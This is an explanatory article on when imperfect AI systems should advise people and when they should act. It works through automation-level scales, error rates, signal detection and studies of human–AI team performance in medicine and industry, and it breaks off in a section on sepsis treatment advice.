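# Imperfect AI systems in critical decisions: when they should advise and when they may act

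## What is the difference between a system that advises and one that decides?

A decision support system helps a person make a choice. For example, it might mark a possible tumour on a scan for a radiologist, or rank loan applications by risk for a bank clerk. Automation also lets the machine carry out the choice. Engineers have argued about how much to automate since at least the 1970s, and the question is hardest where mistakes have serious consequences and the system makes many of them. The usual answer in such cases is to let the system recommend and a person decide. Whether this improves decisions depends on how accurate the person and the system each are, what the person does with the recommendation, and what happens if the person does nothing.

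### One shutdown, four arrangements

Take an invented example. An operator looks after a large compressor in a chemical plant. A fault detector measures the machine's vibration and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles that of a failing bearing. The detector is often wrong. If a bearing fails while the compressor is running, the machine wrecks itself; if the operator stops it for no reason, the plant loses a day's production. The plant's engineers could connect the detector to the decision in four ways:

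- **Advisory role.** An alarm lights up with a recommendation to stop the machine. The operator can stop it, go and look at it, or carry on.
- **Action after consent.** The software prepares the shutdown and asks for confirmation. One press starts it. Without the press, the compressor keeps running.
- **Action unless vetoed.** The software announces a shutdown in sixty seconds and goes through with it unless the operator cancels.
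- **Substitute role.** The software stops the compressor at once and the operator finds out afterwards.

The detector makes the same mistakes in all four roles. Suppose the operator is at the other end of the plant dealing with a leak when the alarm sounds. If the system only advises, or acts only after consent, the compressor keeps running, so a false alarm does no harm but a true one means losing the machine. If the operator has a veto, or the system replaces the operator, the compressor stops, so a true alarm saves the machine but a false one shuts it down needlessly. People tend to describe both consent and veto as keeping "a human in the loop", but the two lead to opposite outcomes when the operator is distracted.

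So the most useful dividing line is between consent and veto. A system has an advisory role, in the broad sense, when nothing happens until a person decides, and this includes systems that act after consent. It has a substitute role when its output takes effect without a person's decision on the case, as happens when the sixty seconds run out without a veto. Regulators' definitions of advice do not always follow this line. A substitute role can be narrow. Under *limited autonomy*, the software might stop the compressor by itself only during night shifts, or only for one well-understood type of fault, and leave everything else to the operator. Under *last-resort action*, which is narrower still, the software acts only when harm is imminent and the operator has not responded or cannot respond in time.

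### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale of such arrangements comes from work on remotely controlled submarines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of an undersea vehicle and its mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot that did such work alone, so the practical question was how much computer help to add. Their scale has ten levels. In the shortened form that later writers use, it runs roughly as follows:

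1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to object, then carries it out.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether the person hears about it.
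10. It decides and acts without regard to the person.

The four versions of the compressor alarm are at levels 4, 5, 6 and 7. Above level 6, the person can't approve or veto the action before it happens, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns about it afterward.

A single scale has an obvious weakness: it treats every increase in automation as a loss of human control, and it gives one number to a system that may do several different jobs. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected. In the same year Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage, in the scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues, has its own range from fully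 manual to fully automatic. The compressor alarm then looks like this:

| Stage | Advisory role | Action after consent | Substitute role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic: sensors record vibration | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic: software compares the pattern with known faults | Automatic | Automatic |
| Choosing | The operator, after a recommendation | The operator, after a recommendation | Automatic |
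| Carrying it out | The operator, by hand | Automatic | Automatic |

The ten levels make it hard to see that the plain alarm and the consent button differ only in the last stage, in who runs the shutdown, and that even the purely advisory version fully automates the first two stages. An operator who sees only a red light, and not the vibration readings behind it, makes the final choice but has very little to base it on except the machine's analysis. An operator who can pull up the readings is much better able to judge that analysis, although both systems are at level 4.

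*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a split between stages in combat aviation. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots in this condition responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots under full automation. Tracking error was higher in manual operation than in either automated condition, and it also differed between the two levels of automation. The paper concludes that pilots should keep the final say over weapon release. This conclusion rests on performance, whereas people more often defend human control over weapons on moral or legal grounds. But a veto over weapon release is valuable largely because the pilot might catch a wrongly identified target, and response time and tracking error don't measure how often that would happen.

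Automating a task also changes the tasks left to the person, and Parasuraman and colleagues made this the main test of a design. They first asked how a given level of automation affects the operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and only then considered the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. On this view, an engineer needs to know more than the detector's accuracy to settle the compressor question.

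### Counting the errors

Accuracy still matters, and one number is not enough to describe it. A detector can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a fault without an alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm without a fault. Suppose the plant's engineers compare the detector's output with the true state of the bearing over 1,000 shifts (the numbers are again invented):

| | Bearing failing | Bearing sound | Total |
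|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alarm | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that have the condition, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detector catches 18 of the 20 failing bearings, a detection rate of 90%. Its *false alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 98 in 980, or 10%. Its *predictive value*, the share of alarms that are true, is 18 in 116, or about 16%.

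Readers who meet these figures for the first time often find the last one hard to square with the others. The detector is right in 900 of 1,000 shifts, and yet five out of six alarms are false. The reason is that sound bearings outnumber failing ones by 49 to 1, so a small share of a very large group swamps a large share of a small one. In general, with detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

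predictive value = *d·b* / (*d·b* + *f*·(1 − *b*))

The same detector's predictive value rises from 16% to 69% on an old compressor whose bearings are failing in 20% of shifts. Predictive value therefore depends on where the detector is used, and a figure from one plant may be badly wrong in another. Overall accuracy can mislead even more. A detector that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right in 980 of the 1,000 shifts.

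A low predictive value also does not by itself rule out automatic action. If every alarm stopped the compressor, the plant would lose 116 days of production and, assuming that a stop always saves the machine, avoid 18 wrecks. Stopping on every alarm would be cheaper than ignoring the detector if a wreck costs more than about 6.4 days of production. A careful operator might do better than either policy by checking each alarm first and stopping the compressor only when the check confirms the fault, but checking takes time that the operator may need for other work.

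### Three results to compare

Telling whether the operator really does better requires measuring the performance of the *person alone*, the *system alone*, and the *assisted person*, who decides with the system's advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it *augmentation* when the assisted person does better than the person alone, and *synergy* when the assisted person does better than both the person alone and the system alone.

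They illustrate the difference with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system on different tasks. For two of the tasks they report these shares of correct answers:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Assisted person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

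Both rows show augmentation, but only the birds show synergy. On the hotel reviews, people advised by the system did 4 percentage points worse than the system alone. Without the middle column, the hotel reviews would look like the better use of advice, because the gain from the first column to the last is 14 points there and 9 on the birds.

Augmentation, meaning whether a person does better with the system than without it, is still the right measure in some settings. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that legal, ethical or safety reasons may rule out full automation. Where full automation is allowed, a comparison that leaves out how the system performs alone cannot show whether a person should be involved.

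Their paper pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so this is mostly evidence about advisory roles. The paper measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the individual scores. Assisted people outscored unassisted people by *g* = 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person scored higher than roughly three quarters of the unassisted. However, the combination scored lower than the better of the person alone and the system alone, at *g* = −0.23.

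Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. They found much the same pattern, with *g* = 0.53 for augmentation across 1,955 results from 420 papers, and *g* = −0.35 for synergy. The synergy figure rests on only 171 results, because fewer than one in ten included a measurement of the AI alone. Those 171 may not be typical, and the rest cannot show whether the person or the system should have decided. Vaccaro and colleagues' own audits of the automated pipeline were also small. Results vary so much between experiments that neither average is much of a guide to any one compressor or hospital.

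### Two intuitions that cannot both be right

Advice seems safe because a person can ignore it. Early medical expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, were built to give advice. MYCIN, which a team at Stanford developed in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Newell's *Foreword* to the team's book about the project describes the program as a consultant that gave advice after a physician described a patient. The book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, says the team wanted physicians to be comfortable with the program and so modelled it on their ordinary dealings with consultants. This arrangement also seems safe, since a physician who disagrees with the program can prescribe something else.

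The program's advice was good. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They added the treatment each patient had received, and asked eight outside experts to judge all the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer. The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. MYCIN and three of the faculty specialists covered every treatable infection. However, the sample was small, and the best specialist was close behind MYCIN at 62.5%.

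The study compared the system alone with the person alone, and did not test physicians assisted by the system. The team had meant to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but *Major Lessons from This Work* records that this experiment "was never undertaken", and the team retired the program's knowledge of infectious diseases in 1978. So nobody found out whether physicians would have ignored MYCIN in the right cases. The safety argument depends on this, because freedom to reject advice protects a patient only if the physician rejects the bad advice and keeps the good. The people in the hotel review experiment were equally free to reject advice, and they gave worse answers than the system had offered them.

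A system too unreliable to act can still be worth consulting. The second intuition, opposite to the first, is that it can't be. This has some force for an operator who has just walked out to the compressor for the fifth false alarm of the week. It also seems odd for a plant manager who won't let the detector control the switch to let it influence the operator who does. But applied strictly, the intuition would have ruled out consulting the Stanford specialists as well as MYCIN, since outside experts rejected more than a third of the prescriptions from every one of them. It would also have ruled out the bird classifier, which was 8 percentage points less accurate than the people it advised and still raised their accuracy from 81% to 90%.

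## How can advice from a system less accurate than its user improve a decision?

The bird classifier could help people more accurate than itself only because it recognised some birds that they got wrong, and because they noticed often enough when to believe it. Advice from any less accurate system can improve a person's decisions only under the same two conditions.

### Two independent signals

Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, shows how much a weak adviser can add at most. Suppose the compressor operator judges how rough the machine sounds. Failing bearings sound rougher on average, but some healthy ones sound rough and some failing ones sound smooth, so the operator's impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for healthy bearings and one for failing ones. The operator's *sensitivity*, written *d′*, is the distance between the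 centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. When *d′* = 0, the curves coincide and the operator is guessing.

If half the bearings are failing and both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should draw the line halfway between the two centres. The share of correct answers is then the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d′*/2. An operator with a *d′* of 1.5 is right 77% of the time, and a detector with a *d′* of 1.0 is right 69% of the time.

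Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, set out the best possible way to combine two such sources. It requires the detector to share the strength of its evidence instead of just a yes or no. It also requires independence: among bearings in the same true condition, a misleading reading from one source must not make a misleading reading from the other more likely. The operator then adds the two readings, weighting each in proportion to its sensitivity, and the combined sensitivity is:

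*d′* (combined) = √(*d′* (person)² + *d′* (system)²)

The squares come from weighting each source by its own *d′*. With weights of 1.5 and 1.0, the centres of the two curves for the weighted sum are 1.5 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 3.25 apart. The standard deviation of the sum is √(1.5² + 1.0²), or 1.80. Dividing 3.25 by 1.80 gives a *d′* of 1.80, which corresponds to 82% correct. So a detector that would be only 69% accurate alone raises the operator's accuracy from 77% to 82%.

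The gain comes from borderline cases. A weak reading rarely outweighs a strong impression, but it can tip a decision that the operator would otherwise have made almost at random. A plain alarm light, which hides the strength of the evidence, can also help if the operator accepts a fainter roughness as proof of a fault when the light is on and requires a louder one when it is off. An operator who shifted this threshold by the ideal amount would be right about 80% of the time, so the light provides most of the benefit of the full reading.

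Bartlett and McCarley also describe cruder strategies. Here is what some of them would do for the same operator, with the detector above and with a poorer one that is right only 60% of the time:

| How the operator uses the detector | Detector at *d′* 1.0 | Detector at *d′* 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 77% | 77% |
| Tosses a coin whenever the two disagree | 73% | 69% |
| Gives both readings equal weight | 81% | 76% |
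| Weights each reading by its sensitivity | 82% | 79% |

Under ideal weighting even the poorer detector helps, while relying on a coin toss makes either detector harmful. Equal weighting is almost as good as ideal weighting with the better detector, but with the poorer one it leaves the operator slightly worse off than having no advice. Real users tend to perform nearer the bottom of this range. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), students' *d′* fell from 1.79 to about 1.6 when they worked with an aid whose *d′* was 1.05. The formula gives an upper limit on performance and shouldn't be used to forecast it.

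Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a system's confidence predicts whether it is right. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a less accurate system can help a person more than a more accurate one if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a person is right in 80% of cases but can't tell which ones. One aid is right 75% of the time and equally confident in every answer, so the person should overrule it whenever they disagree and stays at 80%. Another aid is right only 70% of the time, but it marks half its answers as "sure", and 90% of those are correct. The other half are right 50% of the time. By following the sure answers and ignoring the rest, the person is right in 90% of one half of the cases and 80% of the other, or 85% overall.

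### Two flags for a rare disease

Some decisions need more certainty than either party can supply. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A physician and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of the people who don't, and their errors are independent. In a population of a million this works out as follows:

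| | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| The physician flags them | 700 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| Both flag them | 490 | 100 | 83.1% |

The second flag raises the probability of illness much more than the first, even though both multiply the odds by the same factor. A flag is 70 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one, so each independent flag multiplies the odds of illness by 70. The odds start at 1 to 999. The first flag raises them to 70 to 999, which still leaves the disease improbable, and the second raises them to 4,900 to 999, which makes it likely.

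If the treatment is dangerous enough that physicians want to be at least 50% sure a patient is ill before starting it, neither the system's flag nor the physician's could justify treatment alone. About fifteen in sixteen of the system's flags are false. A hospital that evaluated the system and the physician separately would find both worthless for this decision. Together, they identify 490 ill patients with few mistakes. However, another 510 ill patients are not flagged by both, so a hospital mainly concerned about missed cases would want a different rule, such as further tests for anyone with a single flag.

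This result depends heavily on the physician and the system making their errors independently. Suppose a harmless scar tends to fool both, so that the system flags 20% of the healthy people the physician has flagged, instead of 1%. Then 1,998 healthy people carry both flags, alongside the same 490 patients, and a person with both flags has only about a 20% chance of being ill. Testing the physician and the system separately would not reveal this problem, because the system's overall false alarm rate can still be 1%.

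Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that above a certain correlation between the two parties' errors, no rule that uses only their answers and confidence levels can beat the better party. For two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, they estimate that a correlation of 0.80 is probably above this limit and 0.40 is below it. The formula for the limit is an approximation for parties who do little better than chance, so the exact limit is less certain than the claim that one exists. Their analysis also excludes discussion in which the two parties reach an answer that neither had at the start.

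### New information minus misuse

Advice can contain useful information and still do harm, because the person may handle it badly. Amin and colleagues separate these two effects:

improvement from advice = value of the new information − cost of misuse

The value of the new information is what a perfect reasoner, who already had everything the person knows, would gain by also seeing the advice. It can't be negative, since a perfect reasoner could always ignore the advice. The loss from misuse is how far the person's actual decisions fall short of those the perfect reasoner would make with the same information. The equation holds for several common ways of scoring estimates, including squared error. A person therefore does worse with advice than without it exactly when the loss from misuse exceeds the value of the new information.

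Standard tests of AI systems measure how well a system does alone, not how much it helps a particular user. The system in the rare-disease example is almost useless alone but very valuable to the physician. Conversely, a system that reads the same X-ray as an expert radiologist may score well alone but add almost nothing, because the radiologist has already seen what it detects. A new version with a higher score may have improved only at what the radiologist already did well. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio between a system's value to a particular person and its value alone can be any size from zero upwards.

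The model represents information as a large pool of clues, each a noisy reading of the same unknown quantity. The person averages some of the clues and the system averages some, and a few may be in both sets. The *overlap* is the share of the system's clues that the person already has, so a lower overlap means that more of the system's information is new. If a detector uses nine readings and the operator has already taken six of them into account, the overlap is 0.67.

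Making a system more powerful doesn't necessarily reduce its overlap with its user. If a new version draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share that the user already notices stays roughly the same. The overlap can change if the system gets a new kind of sensor or the user starts paying attention to different things. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend training systems to predict what people miss.

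### Counting the same evidence twice

Their model focuses on one kind of misuse, which economists call *correlation neglect*. This means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. Suppose the operator sees a high temperature on the compressor's gauge and suspects the bearing. Then the detector, which also uses the temperature reading, raises an alarm. The operator becomes more confident, taking the alarm as independent confirmation, but it is partly based on the same reading, so any error in the gauge counts twice.

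Amin and colleagues measure the quality of information by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Let *p* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* that of the person's information, *s* that of the system's, and *λ* the overlap. They assume that the person knows *p*, *h* and *s* correctly and goes wrong only by ignoring *λ*. The average squared errors are then:

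- person alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)
- system alone: 1 / (*p* + *s*)
- assisted person: 1 / *T* + 2*λs* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *s*

The second part of the last expression is the penalty for overlap between the system's clues and the person's. It disappears when the system's clues are all new to the person, because treating the two sources as independent is then correct.

Comparing these errors shows who should decide. The assisted person does better than the person alone when

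*s* > (*p* + *h*)(2*λ* − 1)

If less than half the system's information is familiar, the right-hand side is negative and any advice helps, however weak. Above one half, weak advice does harm, and the system has to reach a minimum precision before the person benefits. At the other end, the system alone does better than the assisted person when

*s* > (*h* − 2*λp* + √((*h* − 2*λp*)² + 8*λh*(*p* + *h*))) / 4*λ*

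Now set *p* and *h* to 1 and the overlap to 0.67. The lower threshold is 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, and the upper one comes to 1.10. These are the errors for a system below, between and above the two thresholds. The last column adds the perfect reasoner, who allows for the overlap:

| System's precision | Person alone | System alone | Assisted person who neglects overlap | Perfect reasoner with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
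| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

With the weakest system, the new information could reduce the person's error by 0.500 − 0.487 = 0.013, but misuse adds 0.510 − 0.487 = 0.023, so the person does better without the advice. At a precision of 0.9, the system is still less precise than the person, whose precision is 1, but the advice helps because the new information reduces error by 0.038 and misuse adds 0.026. At 1.3, advice still helps the person, but the system would do better alone. Even at the most favorable precision, the advised person's error is only about 4% lower than that of the person or the system alone, whichever is better.

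Advice works better than letting either the user or the system decide alone only within a range of system precision, and more overlap narrows that range from both ends. With these values, the range disappears at an overlap of 0.75, and beyond that the more precise of the two should decide alone. At an overlap of 0.45, advice beats both alternatives for any system with a precision below about 1.55.

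Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable system will do better without the person. This conclusion depends on people still misusing advice in the same way. The perfect reasoner beats the system alone in every row of the table, and would continue to as long as the person had any information the system lacked. Training or a better display could therefore raise the level of capability at which the system should take over.

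The thresholds come from a model too simple to apply directly to a hospital or a chemical plant. It assumes that people estimate a quantity, such as a temperature, with bell-shaped errors, that all clues are about equally informative, and that reading the advice takes no time. It also measures performance by squared error, which doesn't distinguish a missed fault from a false alarm. Nobody has measured the overlap in the settings where it would matter most, and Amin and colleagues list this as future work. Even so, the general pattern should still hold, with weak and largely redundant advice the most likely to do harm.

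### Who is right when they disagree?

Researchers can rarely list the clues behind a doctor's opinion, but they can count disagreements. In the earlier example, the operator is right 77% of the time and the detector 69%. If their errors are independent, then out of 100 cases both are right in about 53, only the operator is right in 24, only the detector is right in 16, and both are wrong in 7. If the operator always sticks to a shared answer, the detector's advice can change the decision only in the 40 cases where they disagree.

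*Beyond AI advice* (2026) expresses this as a formula. Let *H* and *A* be the accuracies of the person and the system. Let *r* be the share of right advice that the person accepts in a disagreement, and *w* the share of wrong advice. Then:

assisted accuracy = *HA* + *H*(1 − *A*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *H*)*A* · *r*

If the operator accepts a share *r* of the system's right corrections and a share *w* of its wrong ones, they gain 16*r* cases and lose 24*w*. Advice therefore helps only if the operator accepts right corrections at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones. Accepting half of the right corrections and a fifth of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 80%, while accepting half of each lowers it to 73%, the same as the coin toss. With a less accurate system, the operator would have to be more selective for the advice to help.

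In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) drop the assumption of independent errors. For each case, they look at the person's first answer, the system's answer and the person's final decision. Suppose again that when the first two agree, the final decision always follows them. Then the final decision can differ from the system's answer only where the person overrode the system, and from the person's first answer only where the person switched. So the final decisions are more accurate than the system if the overrides are right more often than wrong, and more accurate than the unaided person if the switches are right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues prove that these two conditions are necessary and together sufficient for synergy.

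A user who is more accurate than the system is right in most of their disagreements. So if the user is mostly right when switching to the system's answer, the user must also be mostly right when overriding it. Advice from a less accurate system therefore produces synergy exactly when the changes of mind it causes are right more often than wrong.

Campagner and colleagues then applied this to seven clinical studies, in all of which clinicians gave an answer, saw the system's answer and decided again. In the table, each pair of numbers counts right decisions first and wrong ones second:

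| Study | Clinicians alone | System alone | Assisted clinicians | Overrides | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
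| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

In the colorectal study, a weaker system improved its users' decisions. The 21 endoscopists were right in 77% of their first answers and the system in 73%, but the assisted endoscopists reached 80%. When they switched to the system's answer, they were right 827 times and wrong 540 times, a net gain of 287. They accepted 77% of the system's right corrections and 36% of its wrong ones, which was selective enough to help. They also sometimes changed an answer on which they and the system had agreed, which the simple version of the theorem excludes. Campagner and colleagues' more general version allows such changes, but requires the gains from overrides and from switches each to outweigh any net loss from them. In this study, 245 of these changes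 were right and 173 were wrong, a further net gain of 72.

In the knee study, the radiologists were 76% accurate on their own and the system was 80% accurate, but the radiologists reached only 77% with the system's help. Most of the changes they made to their diagnoses were correct. However, they overrode the system 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases, so the hospital would have had more correct diagnoses from the system alone.

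All seven studies show at least some augmentation, but only three show synergy: those on spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. These are also the only three in which the system was less accurate than the clinicians. Clinicians who are more accurate than the system achieve synergy by improving on their own unaided score, whereas clinicians with a more accurate system must beat the system's score. They can do that only if their overrides are mostly right, even though the system is right in most disagreements.

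In each of the other four studies, where the combination failed, clinicians kept their own answer in at least two thirds of the disagreements, and in the knee study they did so in 87%. When they kept their own answer, they were wrong more often than right. In the colorectal study, where the combination succeeded, the endoscopists kept their own answer in fewer than half of the disagreements. Campagner and colleagues call the failure a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system may discourage clinicians from correcting it, but their counts don't fit that explanation well.

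Seven studies are too few to establish a rule, and five of them used simulated AI systems, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than those of real systems. The success with spinal X-rays came from a study of seven orthopaedists and 12 images. The counts also mix the effect of the advice with the effect of looking at a case twice. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians made 70 more correct decisions after the advice than before it. More than half of that net gain came from clinicians changing answers that already matched the advice, and the content of the advice can't easily explain those changes.

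### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

A rule fixed in advance for settling disagreements between the user and the system does not guarantee better decisions. Always following whichever is more accurate overall can never beat that party alone. Rules that use confidence, such as following whichever is more confident, can do better, but Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that they are not guaranteed to, even under generous assumptions.

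The theorem assumes that two parties each give a calibrated probability for every case. Calibrated means that among all the patients to whom a doctor gives a 60% chance of illness, 60% are ill. A fixed rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or no. The theorem shows that any such rule will in some situations do worse than the *less* accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party.

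The proof constructs situations that defeat a given rule. Here is a small invented one, with 640 patients:

| Patients | One party's estimate | The other party's estimate | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60% | 10% | Ill |
| 40 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 540 | 10% | 0% | Healthy |

In each row, the doctor gives the higher estimate for half the patients and the system gives it for the other half. Both are calibrated. Each gives an estimate of 60% to 50 patients, of whom 30 are ill, and 10% to 300 patients, of whom 30 are ill. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each makes 50 mistakes. If the more confident of the two decides instead, an estimate of 10% overrides one of 60% because it is further from 50%. All 60 ill patients are then called healthy, which makes 60 mistakes. Averaging the two estimates has the same result.

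Calibration doesn't help here because it describes each party separately. An estimate of 10% is right on average but far too low for the patients to whom the other party gives 60%. Anyone with records of both parties' estimates and the true outcomes would notice that patients with this combination are always ill, and could then classify all 640 patients correctly.

Peng and colleagues identify three ways around the theorem. The first is complete certainty, because if a calibrated party gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, it is safe to follow that party whatever the other one thinks. A hospital could therefore leave decisions to the doctor and let the system override only errors that are certain, or the reverse. A probability of 95% isn't enough for a guarantee. The second is independence, as with the two flags for the rare disease, but a hospital can't assume that a doctor and a system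 are independent when they look at the same scan. The third is data on how the two behave together, which methods for passing selected cases to a person also learn from.

The theorem concerns guarantees and doesn't show how often a sensible rule would fail in practice. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which every mistake counts the same. When accuracy is measured by squared error instead, averaging the two parties' probabilities is never worse than relying on the less accurate party. A person can also do more than apply a fixed rule to two numbers. The endoscopists in the colorectal study could look at the lesion again when the system disagreed with them, which may be why they accepted its right corrections twice as readily as its wrong ones.

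For the compressor, the data Peng and colleagues have in mind would be a log of what the operator thought before each alarm, what the detector showed, and the bearing's actual condition. A log of alarms and failures is enough to calculate the detector's accuracy, but without the operator's first opinion, the plant can't find out in which kinds of disagreement the detector tends to be right.

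## What happens in experiments when professionals get advice that is sometimes wrong?

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, advice helped people on average, but they still did worse than the person alone or the system alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss in percentage points depends on how widely individual scores vary. If their standard deviation is 10 points, the loss is 2.3 points.

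### What the average covers

The individual results vary widely around that average. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute about 98% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance, and they traced part of it to the kind of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination performed worse than the better party by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it performed better by 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to rule out a true figure of zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Diagnosing a patient and stopping a compressor are both choices from a fixed set, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure for critical decisions.

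The relative skill of the person and the system mattered even more. When the person was better, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the system was better, its advice helped people more, raising their scores by *g* = 0.74, but they still scored 0.54 below the system alone.

How far this applies to professionals depends on which experiments were pooled. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that scored the person, the system and the combination, which excludes any task that the person or the system can't do alone. Some experiments tested doctors, but others tested students or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Some measured accuracy on as few as 15 images. The experiments also used tasks chosen to suit a laboratory. A score for overall accuracy counts a missed tumour and a needless biopsy equally.

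In their 2026 update on generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the pooled average may understate the benefit to trained staff. However, gains were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Gains were also larger when the system explained its advice, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect of explanations. These comparisons are exploratory because Vaccaro and colleagues ran many of them without correcting for multiple testing.

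One possible reason for the poor average is that participants rarely had a chance to learn how good their adviser was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examined how the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis were set up. In the typical study, participants judged roughly 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

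Here is how the combination compared with the better party in each group of results:

| Condition | Results | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on the correct answer | 98 | 0.12 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback and an explanation of the advice | 24 | 0.30 |
| An explanation but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |

Only the last figure is clearly different from zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues also point out that people need feedback to be accurate and timely to learn from it. Professionals often don't get such feedback. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out.

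### Physicians with a weak adviser

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure often falls dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how critical care physicians respond to an AI system's advice about these treatments.

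For a given patient, the system searches old hospital records for the 100 most similar moments in other patients' stays and groups them by which of twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressors those patients received. It then recommends the combination with the lowest death rate. Such comparisons can mislead because doctors give more drugs to sicker patients. The system reduces this problem, but doesn't remove it, by comparing patients at a similar level of illness.

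Sivaraman and colleagues first checked the system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 other patients. They scored survival as +15 and death as −15, with small adjustments for changes in the severity of illness along the way. By this measure, following the recommendations would have scored 2.97 higher than the doctors' actual treatment. But the system scored 1.43 lower than the doctors among patients for whom the plausible treatments differed widely, and 2.98 lower among patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems. Neither deficit alone is distinguishable from zero, though in both groups the system did significantly worse relative to the doctors than it did with the remaining patients. The system was therefore weaker than its overall score suggests in the cases where, according to the team's earlier interviews, doctors most want help.

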